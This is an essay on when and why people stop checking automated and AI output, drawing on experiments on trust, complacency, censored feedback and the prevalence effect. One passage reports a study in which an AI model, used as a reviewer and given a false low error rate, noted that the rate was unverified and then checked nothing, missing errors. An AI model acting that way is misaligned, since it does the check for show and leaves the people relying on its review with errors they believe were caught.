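Recent experiments suggest that feedback can change people's choices without teaching them anything. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, ran seven experiments with 540 people, who always knew the full odds. In the main design, participants faced each choice ten times in a row, sometimes with feedback and sometimes without, and gambled more with feedback. But when the experimenters announced in advance that feedback was coming, people on average gambled more from the first choice, before they had seen any outcome. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute this to curiosity about the gamble's outcome or, when people would also see the result of the option they had turned down, to anticipated regret.

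This weakens the comparison in Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer's study, where only one group expected feedback. It does not explain the results on early and late warnings, because both of those groups had feedback throughout.

Nasioulas and colleagues also found that people were less likely to repeat a gamble just after it had paid off, especially when a payoff was rare. They interpret this as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event that has just happened is less likely to happen again soon. Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen describe a related pattern in *Negative Recency in Experience-Based Risky Choice and the Description-Experience Gap*, in which people expect a rare event more as a run without it goes on. An officer who thought like this would grow more nervous with each correct summary and might open a source because an error was "due". The wearing-down loop predicts the opposite.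 But participants in the main design made only ten choices in a row, and the rarest outcome had a 10 percent chance, so these results are poor evidence about runs of 2,000.

### From gambles to staff work

Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, observe that most research on learning from experience uses a simplified task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and see numbers as feedback. These gambles share an important feature with staff work, because in both, taking a risk usually brings a small gain and rarely a large loss, but they differ a good deal in other ways.

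In the warning experiments, the odds were fixed and people knew them, so 50 safe presses were almost no evidence that the risky button was safer than described in the warning. The officer, however, usually cannot learn from a course exactly how often a model will fail on her kind of report, so 2,000 correct items are good evidence that it rarely fails on items like those. Checking somewhat less may therefore be reasonable, depending on how serious an error would be.

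A gambler who takes the risk also sees the outcome at once. If the officer takes the risk of skipping a check, it may feel like another success, but she won't learn whether the summary was right unless she opens the source. The curiosity that pushed people to gamble in the laboratory should therefore push her to check.

She is even less likely to learn whether skipping the check was a good decision or a lucky one. This may matter, since Haffke and Hübner (2015), in *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, found that showing people the outcomes of their gambles did little to change their choices. People chose better only when the experimenters signalled whether each choice was right.

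Military training gives people instructions, such as "open every source", as well as descriptions of the odds, such as "the model gets one item in 2,000 wrong". Viúdez and colleagues cite separate research in which people often kept following instructions even when the outcomes favoured something else. They could not reconcile this with the finding that people neglect descriptions, and their own experiment did not resolve it. An order to check might affect behaviour for longer than a statistic about errors, particularly in an organisation where disobeying an order has consequences.

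The gambles make it plausible that months of good results could outweigh a warning, and they give a reason to tie warnings to real decisions. But they differ too much from staff work to be used to predict how quickly an officer will stop checking.

### What a failure does to trust

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes when automation fails. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps by hand or leave them on automatic. After each run, they rated their trust in the system. Trust fell when a pump developed a fault and took several runs to recover after the fault had gone, though the plant's performance recovered sooner. When a fault persisted, trust still partly recovered as people learned to work around it.

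Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Trust after a given run depended on the plant's performance and faults in that run and the one before, and also on the previous level of trust. Because trust partly carries over from one run to the next, it recovers gradually, and restoring it fully takes more than one good run.

For the officer, slow recovery may still be fast enough to finish long before the next failure. Suppose that she learns of the bridge error in week eleven, and that it takes a month of correct summaries for her trust to return. If the model continues to make about one error every eleven weeks, she will usually be back to her old level of trust well before the next one. (The month is only an illustration. Nobody can convert runs of a simulated plant into weeks on a staff.)

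People's trust in a system can also differ from how much they check it. Lee and Moray recorded people's stated trust and how they controlled the plant, but not how often they checked it. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, stated trust did not track monitoring. An officer might therefore say she no longer trusts the model and still not open the sources on a busy afternoon, or trust it again and keep checking because she was embarrassed about the bridge.

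### The first failure

If discovering a failure restores checking, people should handle a machine's first failure worse than its later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. There is strong reason to expect it, because someone who has never seen the machine fail has had no chance to learn what a failure looks like or what to do about it.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied first failures in 2015. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with the help of an automated aid. After several trials with perfect advice, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both failures hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while losing the aid mainly slowed people down. An officer whose model is offline for a morning knows that she has to read the engineers' report herself, but she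 can't tell from the figure of 60 tonnes that she needs to.

The experiment shows that a first failure can do serious damage after a short run of good advice. But showing a first-failure effect requires comparing the first failure with later ones.

The older monitoring experiments show little sign that people improved after the first failure. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability faced dozens of failures, but they caught a smaller share than Molloy and Parasuraman's busy participants, who each faced only one. If early failures put people on their guard, we might expect the opposite. The comparison is rough because the sessions differed in length and in other ways. The result may be partly because the 1993 participants did not know about the failures they had missed, so they had less to learn from.

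A first failure does not have to surprise people. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, instructions to expect lower reliability had some of the effect that an earlier failure would have had.

Even a clear difference between first and later failures would be hard to interpret. The first failure often follows the longest unbroken run of correct results, and it is also the first one the person has to respond to. By the second, she has had practice and may be watching more closely, but she may also be more tired. To find out whether the length of the run matters, experimenters would have to vary when the first failure occurs and give people practice at handling failures beforehand.

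The effect, whatever its size, depends on the officer learning of the failure. She will hear about it if a 50-tonne vehicle damages the bridge, but if the convoy takes another road, the wrong figure may stay in the file and she will count that summary as correct.

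## When checking stops, and whether stopping is a mistake

When a user mistakes an error for a correct result, the next check seems less worthwhile than it is. A small model can show how much this matters and when a sensible person would stop checking. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the effect, not to predict how real staff would behave.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a new colleague joins the officer's staff and has the language model write one-page summaries for him. Whether he should compare a summary with its sources depends on four quantities:

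- *p*, the probability, as he sees it, that the summary contains a serious error
- *d*, the chance that a check would catch the error
- *L*, the loss if the error goes out
- *c*, the cost of the check

A check pays when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Say that he catches four errors in five (*d* = 0.8), that an error takes 600 minutes of somebody's time to put right, and that a check takes 10 minutes. A check then pays as long as *p* is above 10 / (0.8 × 600), which is 1/48, or about 2.1 percent. If 5 percent of summaries contain a serious error, a check saves 24 minutes on average and costs 10. (Minutes are a poor unit for a collapsed bridge, but the rule works in any unit that suits both the loss and the cost.)

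### Twenty-nine clean summaries

His instructor told him that 5 percent of summaries contain a serious error. Suppose he gives this as much weight as having seen 20 summaries himself, one of them with a serious error. After *n* more summaries in which he finds no serious error, his tally is one in 20 + *n*, so *p* = 1/(20 + *n*).

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) uses a more general form of the same rule. In the theory, people treat a stated reliability as equivalent to a certain number of cases and average it with the results they see. If they see no errors, their estimate of the error rate falls below the stated rate, and it falls faster when the stated rate counts for fewer cases. Trattner has simulated the theory but not tested it on people. The weight of 20 cases used here is a guess.

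After 28 clean summaries, the colleague's estimate of the error rate is exactly 1/48, and a check just breaks even. After the 29th, checking is no longer worth the time, so he stops. By then he has spent a little under five hours checking.

If the model gets only one summary in 2,000 wrong, he is right to stop. But if the instructor's 5 percent was correct, each check had a 4 percent chance of finding an error (0.05 × 0.8), and the chance of finding none in 29 checks was 0.96^29, or about 31 percent. Each check would still save an average of 24 minutes and take 10, so by stopping he loses an average of 14 minutes on every later summary. He might also find an error or two, check for longer, and then stop during a later clean run. Including those cases, the chance that he eventually stops by mistake is about 40 percent.

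He did little wrong. Twenty-nine clean checks in a row are weak evidence that a machine is excellent, because a machine that gets 5 percent of summaries wrong would produce the same run almost a third of the time, while an excellent one would do so nearly every time. His one mistake was treating each clean check as proof that the summary was correct, although he knew that his checks miss one error in five. If he had allowed for that, he would have checked about seven more summaries.

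His checks may also be worse than he thinks. If they catch only 30 percent of errors, the chance of 29 clean results at a 5 percent error rate rises to about 65 percent. Stopping is then the right decision, because each check saves only 9 minutes on average and takes 10. But he stopped because he thinks the summaries are good, and he doesn't realize that his checks miss most errors. He estimates that an unchecked summary loses him about 12 minutes on average, when the true figure is 30, so he sees no reason to look for the better way of checking that he needs.

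The stopping point moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Clean summaries before he stops | Chance of a clean run that long if the true error rate is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 29 | 31 percent |
| Checks catch 30 percent of errors, but he believes 80 percent | 29 | 65 percent |
| An error costs 1,200 minutes, or a check takes 5 minutes | 77 | 4 percent |
| He gives the instructor's figure the weight of 100 cases | 141 | 0.3 percent |

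Holding firmly to the warning protects him well, but if the machine is excellent, he takes more than 23 hours to find that out instead of five.

A larger loss also keeps him checking for longer, but it makes rarer errors worth catching too. Suppose an error loses him 6,000 minutes and 0.5 percent of summaries contain one. A check is again worth 24 minutes. He stops after 461 clean summaries, and he still has a 16 percent chance of getting that far without finding an error.

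People do not necessarily ask for more evidence when more is at stake. Aerossurance recounts a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site with trains still running, and nothing had happened. They assumed they could do it again after lunch, though their lives were at stake and one safe walk was hardly any evidence that the next would be safe.

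### After he stops

From the 30th summary on, the colleague finds no errors because he isn't looking for any. His feedback is censored, which means he gets none on outputs that nobody checked, and he may count the errors in them as successes.

At a 5 percent error rate, about ten of the next 200 summaries will contain a serious error. If he counts all 200 as correct because nobody complained, his estimate of the error rate drops from 1/49 (2 percent) to 1/249 (0.4 percent). If he counts only the summaries he checked, it stays at 1/49. He doesn't check ordinary summaries in either case, but the difference matters for important ones. At 1/49, he would still check any summary in which an error could waste more than about 613 minutes, but at 1/249 he would check only if it could waste more than 3,100 minutes, which is over 50 hours.

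The difference matters again when events reveal an error. Suppose the last of the 200 summaries causes an obvious problem. If he has counted only the cases he knows about, his tally becomes two errors in 50, or 4 percent, and he checks at least the next 47 summaries. If he has counted every quiet summary as a success, his tally is two errors in 249, which is still below the threshold, and he would not resume checking until he knew about five of the ten or so errors. Real people probably react more strongly, since Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected later behaviour more than correct results did.

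A checker who relies on events to reveal errors usually learns of an error only through the loss it causes. Some errors also take much longer to surface than others. He will find out about a wrong meeting time the same day, but he may never find out about a wrong reading of an opponent's intentions. Seeded errors, which are known errors planted in the workflow, could give him feedback without the loss.

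*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, a mathematical study in *Management Science*, examines a related problem in which a decision maker, such as a doctor deciding on biopsies, supervises a machine's recommendations but learns whether the machine was right only if she acts. If the machine recommends against a biopsy and she agrees, she never finds out whether the patient needed one. Under some conditions, she keeps overruling the machine regularly and never settles which of them is better. Under others, she may wrongly conclude that the machine is better.

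The doctor gets some feedback from treating patients, but the colleague gets it only by opening a source, which he has stopped doing. Trattner's theory concerns the opposite situation, in which a correct explanation from an independent source follows every answer. People in that setting learn of every error whether or not they checked, so their estimates can recover, but very little staff work provides such feedback.

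### The value of finding out

The threshold rule leaves out what the colleague learns about the machine from each check. By his own estimate, a 30th check would take 10 minutes and save 9.8, so he would lose about 12 seconds. If his estimate is wrong, he loses an average of 14 minutes on each summary he doesn't check, possibly for months. Someone who planned ahead would therefore keep checking past the 29th summary and then switch to checking a sample.

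This is also the only reason in the model to check, say, one summary in five. If all summaries are alike and he doesn't want to keep learning, checking is worthwhile either for all of them or for none. In practice summaries differ, so he could sensibly stop checking supply returns while still checking engineering surveys.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how to measure the time that AI saves, requires 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below the threshold before checking stops. The number of summaries that must be checked, with no errors found, is roughly three divided by the threshold. For a threshold of 1/48, that is 143 summaries, or almost 24 hours of checking, assuming the checks miss nothing. The colleague's 29 clean summaries were enough to bring his best guess of the error rate below the threshold, but far too few to give him that confidence.

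Lijo also calculates that trusting a machine too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In his example, a missed error wastes ten hours, and finding an error takes five minutes on average. Suppose the machine gets 10 percent of drafts wrong. A worker who thinks it is ten times better than that loses about 34 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is ten times worse loses about 7.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, using the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check financial briefs against company filings. Under the instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore saves time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error. The true rate was 30 percent. When Lijo gave the reviewers the true rate, they looked up at least some figures in all 40 briefs and missed no errors. When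 he told them it was 3 percent, they looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 and missed errors in 22.5 percent of briefs. Giving the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

Warning the model to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing. The result shows that correct arithmetic can lead a model to skip checking when the error rate it uses is false. But the model was given the costs, which people seldom know, so the result is not evidence about how people behave.

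### Whose loss counts

So far the colleague has counted all 600 minutes as his own time. Suppose instead that other people would do most of the work of fixing an error, and he would lose only an embarrassing hour. His threshold is then 10 / (0.8 × 60), or about 21 percent, and he never starts checking, even if he fully believes the instructor's warning.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analysed this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker weighs his own costs and benefits to decide whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. His institution has different stakes and sees only how the task turned out. They proved that even a worker who reasons perfectly and has no psychological bias can verify too little for the institution. A small difference in skill at spotting errors can also determine whether a worker verifies the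 AI's work or passes it on unread.

A long run of correct output therefore doesn't always explain why someone doesn't check. One rough test is whether they ever checked. If they opened the sources for the first month and then stopped, a plausible explanation is that they came to trust the output. If they never opened the sources, they may bear too little of the loss from errors to bother checking. Seeing more errors would do little to change that unless the errors also harmed them.

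### Can somebody check correctly and still miss a failure?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacent" in 2000, partly because it implies blame. They also argued, as Moray did again in 2003, that rarely checking a reliable machine can be the best policy, because checking takes time from other work. Even a person who follows this policy perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers therefore have to establish how much checking was right and then show that the person did less.

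Cost models support the first part of this argument. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculated when a user should stop to confirm an AI agent's work on a 16-step task. When the agent got at most 70 percent of steps right, the best plan was to confirm nearly every step. When it got 99 percent right, the best plan was to confirm once, at the end.

Lijo's model also supports the claim that good checkers miss things. Unlike the colleague's all-or-nothing rule, it lets a worker choose how long to spend on each check. Workers find the most errors in the first few minutes, so short checks remain worthwhile after a full ten-minute check no longer is. With the figures in Lijo's example, the best length is about nine minutes at an error rate of 5 percent and about four minutes at 2 percent. Below 0.85 percent, the worker should not check at all. At any higher rate, a worker who checks for the best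 length of time still misses an error in 0.85 percent of drafts. As the machine improves toward that threshold, his checks should get shorter, but he will miss just as many errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey answered the objection in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that a claim of complacency needs a standard for how much checking is enough, and pointed to experiments by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) that had one. In those experiments, the task determined which readings people needed to verify the machine's diagnosis, and they opened fewer than they needed.

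This answers half of the objection, because it compares people's checking with a definite standard. But that standard is full verification, and nobody worked out whether the last reading was worth opening.

Suppose that a full check consists of four readings, each taking 2.5 minutes, and that they expose 50, 20, 8 and 2 percent of possible errors. Together they catch 80 percent of errors in ten minutes, like the colleague's check. With an error rate of 5 percent and 600 minutes lost per missed error, the first reading saves an average of 15 minutes, the second 6, the third 2.4 and the fourth 0.6. The third and fourth save less time than they take, so the best policy is to open two and stop. Someone who did so would score 50 percent against the standard of full verification and look badly complacent. If each reading took two seconds, all four would be worth opening and the low score would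 reflect a real shortfall. The standard is reasonable when checks are quick and errors are serious, but somebody has to show that both conditions held.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to build a standard for monitoring that includes a penalty for looking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier results, people with constant, highly reliable automation had incurred a higher penalty than others, which counts against the claim that they were monitoring as well as they could. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency as the explanation.

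In their model, the best monitoring strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the colleague's model, a more reliable machine should be checked less often. Both models can be right because they describe different tasks, but a researcher who picks the wrong one could mistake a careful person for a complacent one, or the reverse.

The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh offers a way around the problem of weighing missed failures against the effort of checking. People whose automation varied in reliability caught far more of its failures than people whose automation had constant reliability, and they did no worse at their other tasks. The constant group could apparently have caught many more failures without neglecting anything else, so its 33 percent detection rate is hard to defend as the best policy. The better monitors may have worked harder in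 ways that nobody measured, but the extra effort would have to be large to justify missing two failures in three.

The people who missed those failures may still have acted sensibly on what they knew. They never learned of the faults they missed, so their feedback was censored, as the colleague's was. Moray and Inagaki were right that a miss does not show that a person behaved badly. But a person can become complacent by following a reasonable rule, as the colleague does by stopping after 29 clean summaries from a machine with a 5 percent error rate.

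To tell whether a person who missed an AI's error was complacent or unlucky, an investigator would need to know how often the person had been checking, how much effort each check took, and roughly how often the AI made errors. The estimate of the error rate would have to come from someone who had kept checking.

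## How checks shrink, and why complete checks still fail

Counting how often someone opens the sources can make a poor check look like a good one. The best evidence for this comes from two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. The participants knew how to check a machine's advice, had been told to do it, and were a few clicks away from the information that would have exposed the machine's error.

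### Checking a diagnosis

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students each supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system regulated oxygen, pressure and other conditions by itself until something broke, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open. A red alarm then came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Each student also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

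Fourteen of the students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 had a computer aid that named the fault when the alarm came on. For a third of them, the aid did nothing else. For another third it also listed the steps to take, and for the rest it carried out those steps once the student approved the diagnosis.

Students clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading for ten seconds, and the experimenters logged each click. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, students also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded, because two different faults produced the same readings.

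Beforehand, the students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand, and all passed a test on it. The experimenters then introduced the aid, said it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned the students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right in every practice trial.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and the last. In the middle three, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

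Until that point, students who had the aid ordered the right repair first time in nearly every case, compared with about 91 percent of cases for those working by hand. They also found the work less demanding.

### Which checks went first

Manzey and colleagues determined in advance which readings were necessary to settle each diagnosis and which were useful but optional. Over the three blocks, students opened fewer and fewer of the optional readings but still opened about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones, with no significant decline.

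Manzey and colleagues considered this a sensible way to save time. The students had learned which readings could prove a diagnosis wrong and stopped checking the others, which is similar to the best strategy under the cost model for the officer's new colleague.

The students did skip some necessary checks, mostly laborious ones. They completed 97.6 percent of the steps for the simplest faults but 91.1 percent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the students whose aid carried out the repairs checked less than the others, usually opening the readings but leaving out the adjustments to the system that checking required. After these students approved a diagnosis, the aid made such adjustments itself, and Manzey and colleagues suggested that the habit of leaving adjustments to the aid had spread to checking.

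If staff officers save effort in the same way, they will keep comparing figures with the cited page long after they stop tracing a figure through three annexes. The errors they miss would then tend to be those that take the most work to find.

### The first wrong diagnosis

When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose.

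The wrong diagnosis was accepted by 43 percent of students with the simplest aid, 50 percent with the one that listed steps and 36 percent with the one that carried them out. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. However, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported in 2007 that, in a simulated command and control task, wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific decision.

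In the click logs, only seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair. On average, the students who were fooled had not opened significantly fewer of the necessary readings than the students who caught the error.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had in earlier blocks, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had taken about the same time before the failure, so the students who caught the error were not simply slower readers. They probably slowed down because they had noticed that something didn't fit.

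These times show that the 11 students did not react to the contradiction, but not why. The students may never have taken it in, or they may have noticed it and dismissed it immediately. Manzey and colleagues thought dismissal unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. They accepted that the data could not show which explanation was right, and designed the second experiment partly to find out.

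### What the students remembered

The second experiment used 88 new students and only the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's last diagnosis, which was wrong, the simulation stopped. The student then had to say what the aid had diagnosed, which readings she had opened, and how the important ones related to each other. (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already described this experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers are one piece of evidence.)

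Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower than normal. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed he had opened both.

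The remaining student reported all the contradictory readings correctly and had still accepted the diagnosis. He could not give a clear reason.

Only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had opened, so it is unlikely that the questions were simply too hard.

The three students may instead have seen the low flow and misremembered it after accepting a diagnosis that implied normal flow. Asking them immediately made this less likely but could not rule it out. Four students are also very few to base a theory on, but the result is more credible because other researchers had found the same thing in different ways.

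In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss automation failures because they are looking somewhere else. They placed the automated gauges on top of the display participants used for a manual tracking task, so that both were in view together. Participants still monitored the automation poorly. In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked airline pilots' eyes in a simulator and found that some looked directly at the autopilot's mode indicator, then acted as if the autopilot were in a different mode.

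### Three routes to the same mistake

Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can end up following wrong advice in three ways:

- They do not make the check, or they leave out a part of it that would have exposed the error.
- They make the check without attention, so they look at the contradictory evidence but do not take it in.
- They take in the contradictory evidence but discount it and follow the machine.

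Across both experiments, 29 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of its run. Thirteen had skipped a necessary check, while the other 16 had completed them all. Only the second experiment tested recall, which is needed to distinguish inattention from discounting. In that experiment, inattention was four times as common as discounting.

The proportions would probably be different elsewhere. In this simulation, comparing the right readings always settled the correct answer, so students had little room to explain a contradiction away. Pilots in a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder faced a more ambiguous problem. Their aid identified where ice was forming on the aircraft, and when it was wrong, some pilots followed it even though how the aircraft handled contradicted it. It is hard to tell whether they failed to notice the handling or trusted the aid more.

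More than half of the students who were fooled had opened all the necessary evidence. Similarly, an organisation that logs which source documents its staff open can use the log to prove that a check was skipped, but not that staff who opened the documents actually checked them.

### One failure against twenty successes

The second experiment also tested how experience with the aid affects checking. For half the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the final wrong one. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks but ended the session after one or four, so nobody could predict when it would end.

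Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had not experienced the early failure rated the aid as increasingly trustworthy over the first three blocks. Those who had experienced it gave much lower ratings, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure.

The early failure also made students check more thoroughly. Those who had seen it opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not. The gap lasted for the whole session, even as trust recovered. At the end, two of the 44 students who had seen the failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. These results are one of the main arguments for letting people experience failures during training.

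Correct diagnoses had much less effect. Five of the 44 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row accepted the error, compared with six of the 44 who had seen only five. Among students with no earlier failure, three accepted it after the longer run and six after the shorter one, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

It makes sense for a failure to count for more. A student who expects the aid to be right learns very little when it is right again, but a single failure shows her that the warning in her training was true. It also gives her a reason to open readings and pay attention to what they show, which may be why the early failure reduced mistakes so sharply while raising the share of readings opened by only a few percentage points.

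This is more encouraging for the officer than Lee and Moray's results on trust in the pasteurisation plant. A month after the bridge error, she might be fully confident in the model again but still be opening the engineers' reports.

However, students who had accepted the early wrong diagnosis found out within minutes, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair order. The officer usually gets no such signal when she passes on a wrong summary.

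The finding that 20 correct diagnoses did no more harm than five is also weak reassurance. Only 11 students made the mistake, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The longest session lasted about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues pointed out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work. Bailey and Scerbo did find that monitoring declined as participants gained experience over three sessions.

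The type of task may also explain why necessary checks held up so well here. An alarm signaled exactly when the students needed to check, and they had just learned a procedure for doing it. People supervising gauges had to remember to look without a prompt. Staff work is somewhere in between, because a new summary prompts staff to check it, but a deadline or a ringing telephone can draw them to something else.

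### When errors are rare

Even someone who distrusts a machine completely and checks everything is likely to miss errors that are very rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that somewhat resembled luggage X-rays. The experimenters varied how often a tool appeared but kept the tools equally easy to see.

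| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 1 percent | 30 percent |

The volunteers missed more targets because they had learned from experience that there was usually nothing to find. They could not have been relying on a machine, because no machine advised them.

Rare targets change how people search in two ways. First, people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), a review of baggage screening research, reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to answer that there is no target. Second, people become less willing to say they have found something. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that they typically raise fewer false alarms as well as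 finding fewer real targets. They may see a doubtful shape and decide it is probably harmless.

Some laboratory misses are slips. A person who has answered "nothing there" 50 times in a row may press the key again before she has finished looking. With simple images, most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared when experimenters let people correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe showed in 2009 that with images resembling luggage, people who could correct their answers still missed many of the rare targets.

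### Do professionals do better?

Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners in 2013, during the final evaluation of their training. At most 5 percent of the simulated bags contained a threat in most blocks, but half did in one block. The screeners missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare. The comparison is not a clean one, because they were told whether they were right only in the block with many threats, and that feedback may have helped them too. (Airports also plant images of threats among real luggage, which makes threats less rare.)

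A study of breast cancer screening came closer to ordinary work. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists later read the same cases in a single session in which half the images showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a HealthManagement report on the study, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the session.

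The radiologists knew the later session was a study, so they may have taken more care. Radiologists who expect more cancer also tend to call more healthy images suspicious. But the images were the same and the radiologists were experts, so neither harder cases nor inexperience can explain the gap. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggested that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. He added that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect, and that telling yourself the search is important will not remove it.

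Targets can also be much rarer than the 1 percent in the 2005 experiment. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied data from a mobile game where players screen luggage for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may account for some of the difference.

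Errors from the officer's model are rarer still, at roughly 0.05 percent of items. Reading a report is not much like scanning a suitcase, so it does not follow that she will find only 27 percent of those errors. How far the prevalence effect carries over depends on what she is checking.

Like someone reading a medical image, she can take her time. In Mackworth's experiment, the pointer's double jump was over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a paper on this kind of search, points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. People still miss rare targets in those images, so having the engineers' report open on her desk will not necessarily protect her.

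But comparing 60 tonnes with 40 requires little searching once she has found the right line. Checking identity cards is a closer comparison, since the guard has the photograph and the face in front of him. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found that "security professionals fail to detect low prevalence fake IDs". Other checks are more like searching luggage. If a summary states that the engineers found no damage to the bridge, the officer has to look through the whole report for damage that is probably not there.

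*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as particularly hard to reduce, and cites evidence that drivers also become less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

A more reliable machine is still preferable, even though people miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a person checks 1,000 items and misses errors at the rates in the 2005 experiment. If 100 of the items are wrong, she misses 16 errors, and if ten are wrong, she misses three. When the machine makes one-tenth as many errors, the number that get through falls by about a factor of five.

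The cost model for the officer's colleague assumed that he catches 80 percent of errors however rare they are. The prevalence effect undermines that assumption, and his checks may get worse as the machine improves.

### Three ways to miss the bridge

No participant in these experiments was checking a language model's output, so what follows is an inference from the results. The bridge summary, which has 60 tonnes instead of 40, is again the example.

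The officer might not open the report at all, which is the most familiar kind of complacency and the easiest to detect afterward. Or she might do only part of the check, for example by confirming that the report exists and concerns the right bridge without reading the table of load limits. The students' behaviour suggests that she would drop the most laborious step first.

Or she might open the report and skim the table. She has found the expected figure 2,000 times before, so she expects to see 60 and closes the file believing that she has seen it. If asked a minute later, she might say in good faith that the report gives 60 tonnes, much as three of the students reported a normal flow of nitrogen. A rule that she must open every source would not help, because she did open the report.

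Finally, she might read 40 tonnes correctly and explain it away. She might suppose that the engineers have reinforced the bridge since the survey, or that 40 is the limit for civilian traffic, and that the model took the higher figure from another document in the file. Only one of the 11 students in the second experiment accepted the diagnosis despite knowing that the readings contradicted it, but their readings were current and could mean only one thing. Military reports go out of date, use different definitions and often disagree, so the officer will frequently see contradictions that have an innocent explanation. The better the model's record, the more plausible it will seem that this contradiction has one too.

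## What training achieves before experience takes over

The officer's course taught her to check every citation and figure, and for ten weeks she did. If she later stops, months of good results may have undone her training. Or the training may have had little effect, and she may have checked at first only because the model was new to her. To tell which, we need to know how much training changes people's checking right after the course, and how much of that change survives a run of correct output. Researchers know a fair amount about the immediate effect but very little about how long it lasts.

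### More practice

Extra practice does not seem to help much. Indramani Singh and colleagues reported in 2001 that longer manual training did not eliminate complacency in a flight simulation. In a later experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh, 120 non-pilots practised by hand for ten minutes, then trained for 30 or 60 minutes with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. Constant high reliability increased complacency, and the researchers' summary mentions no benefit from the extra half hour.

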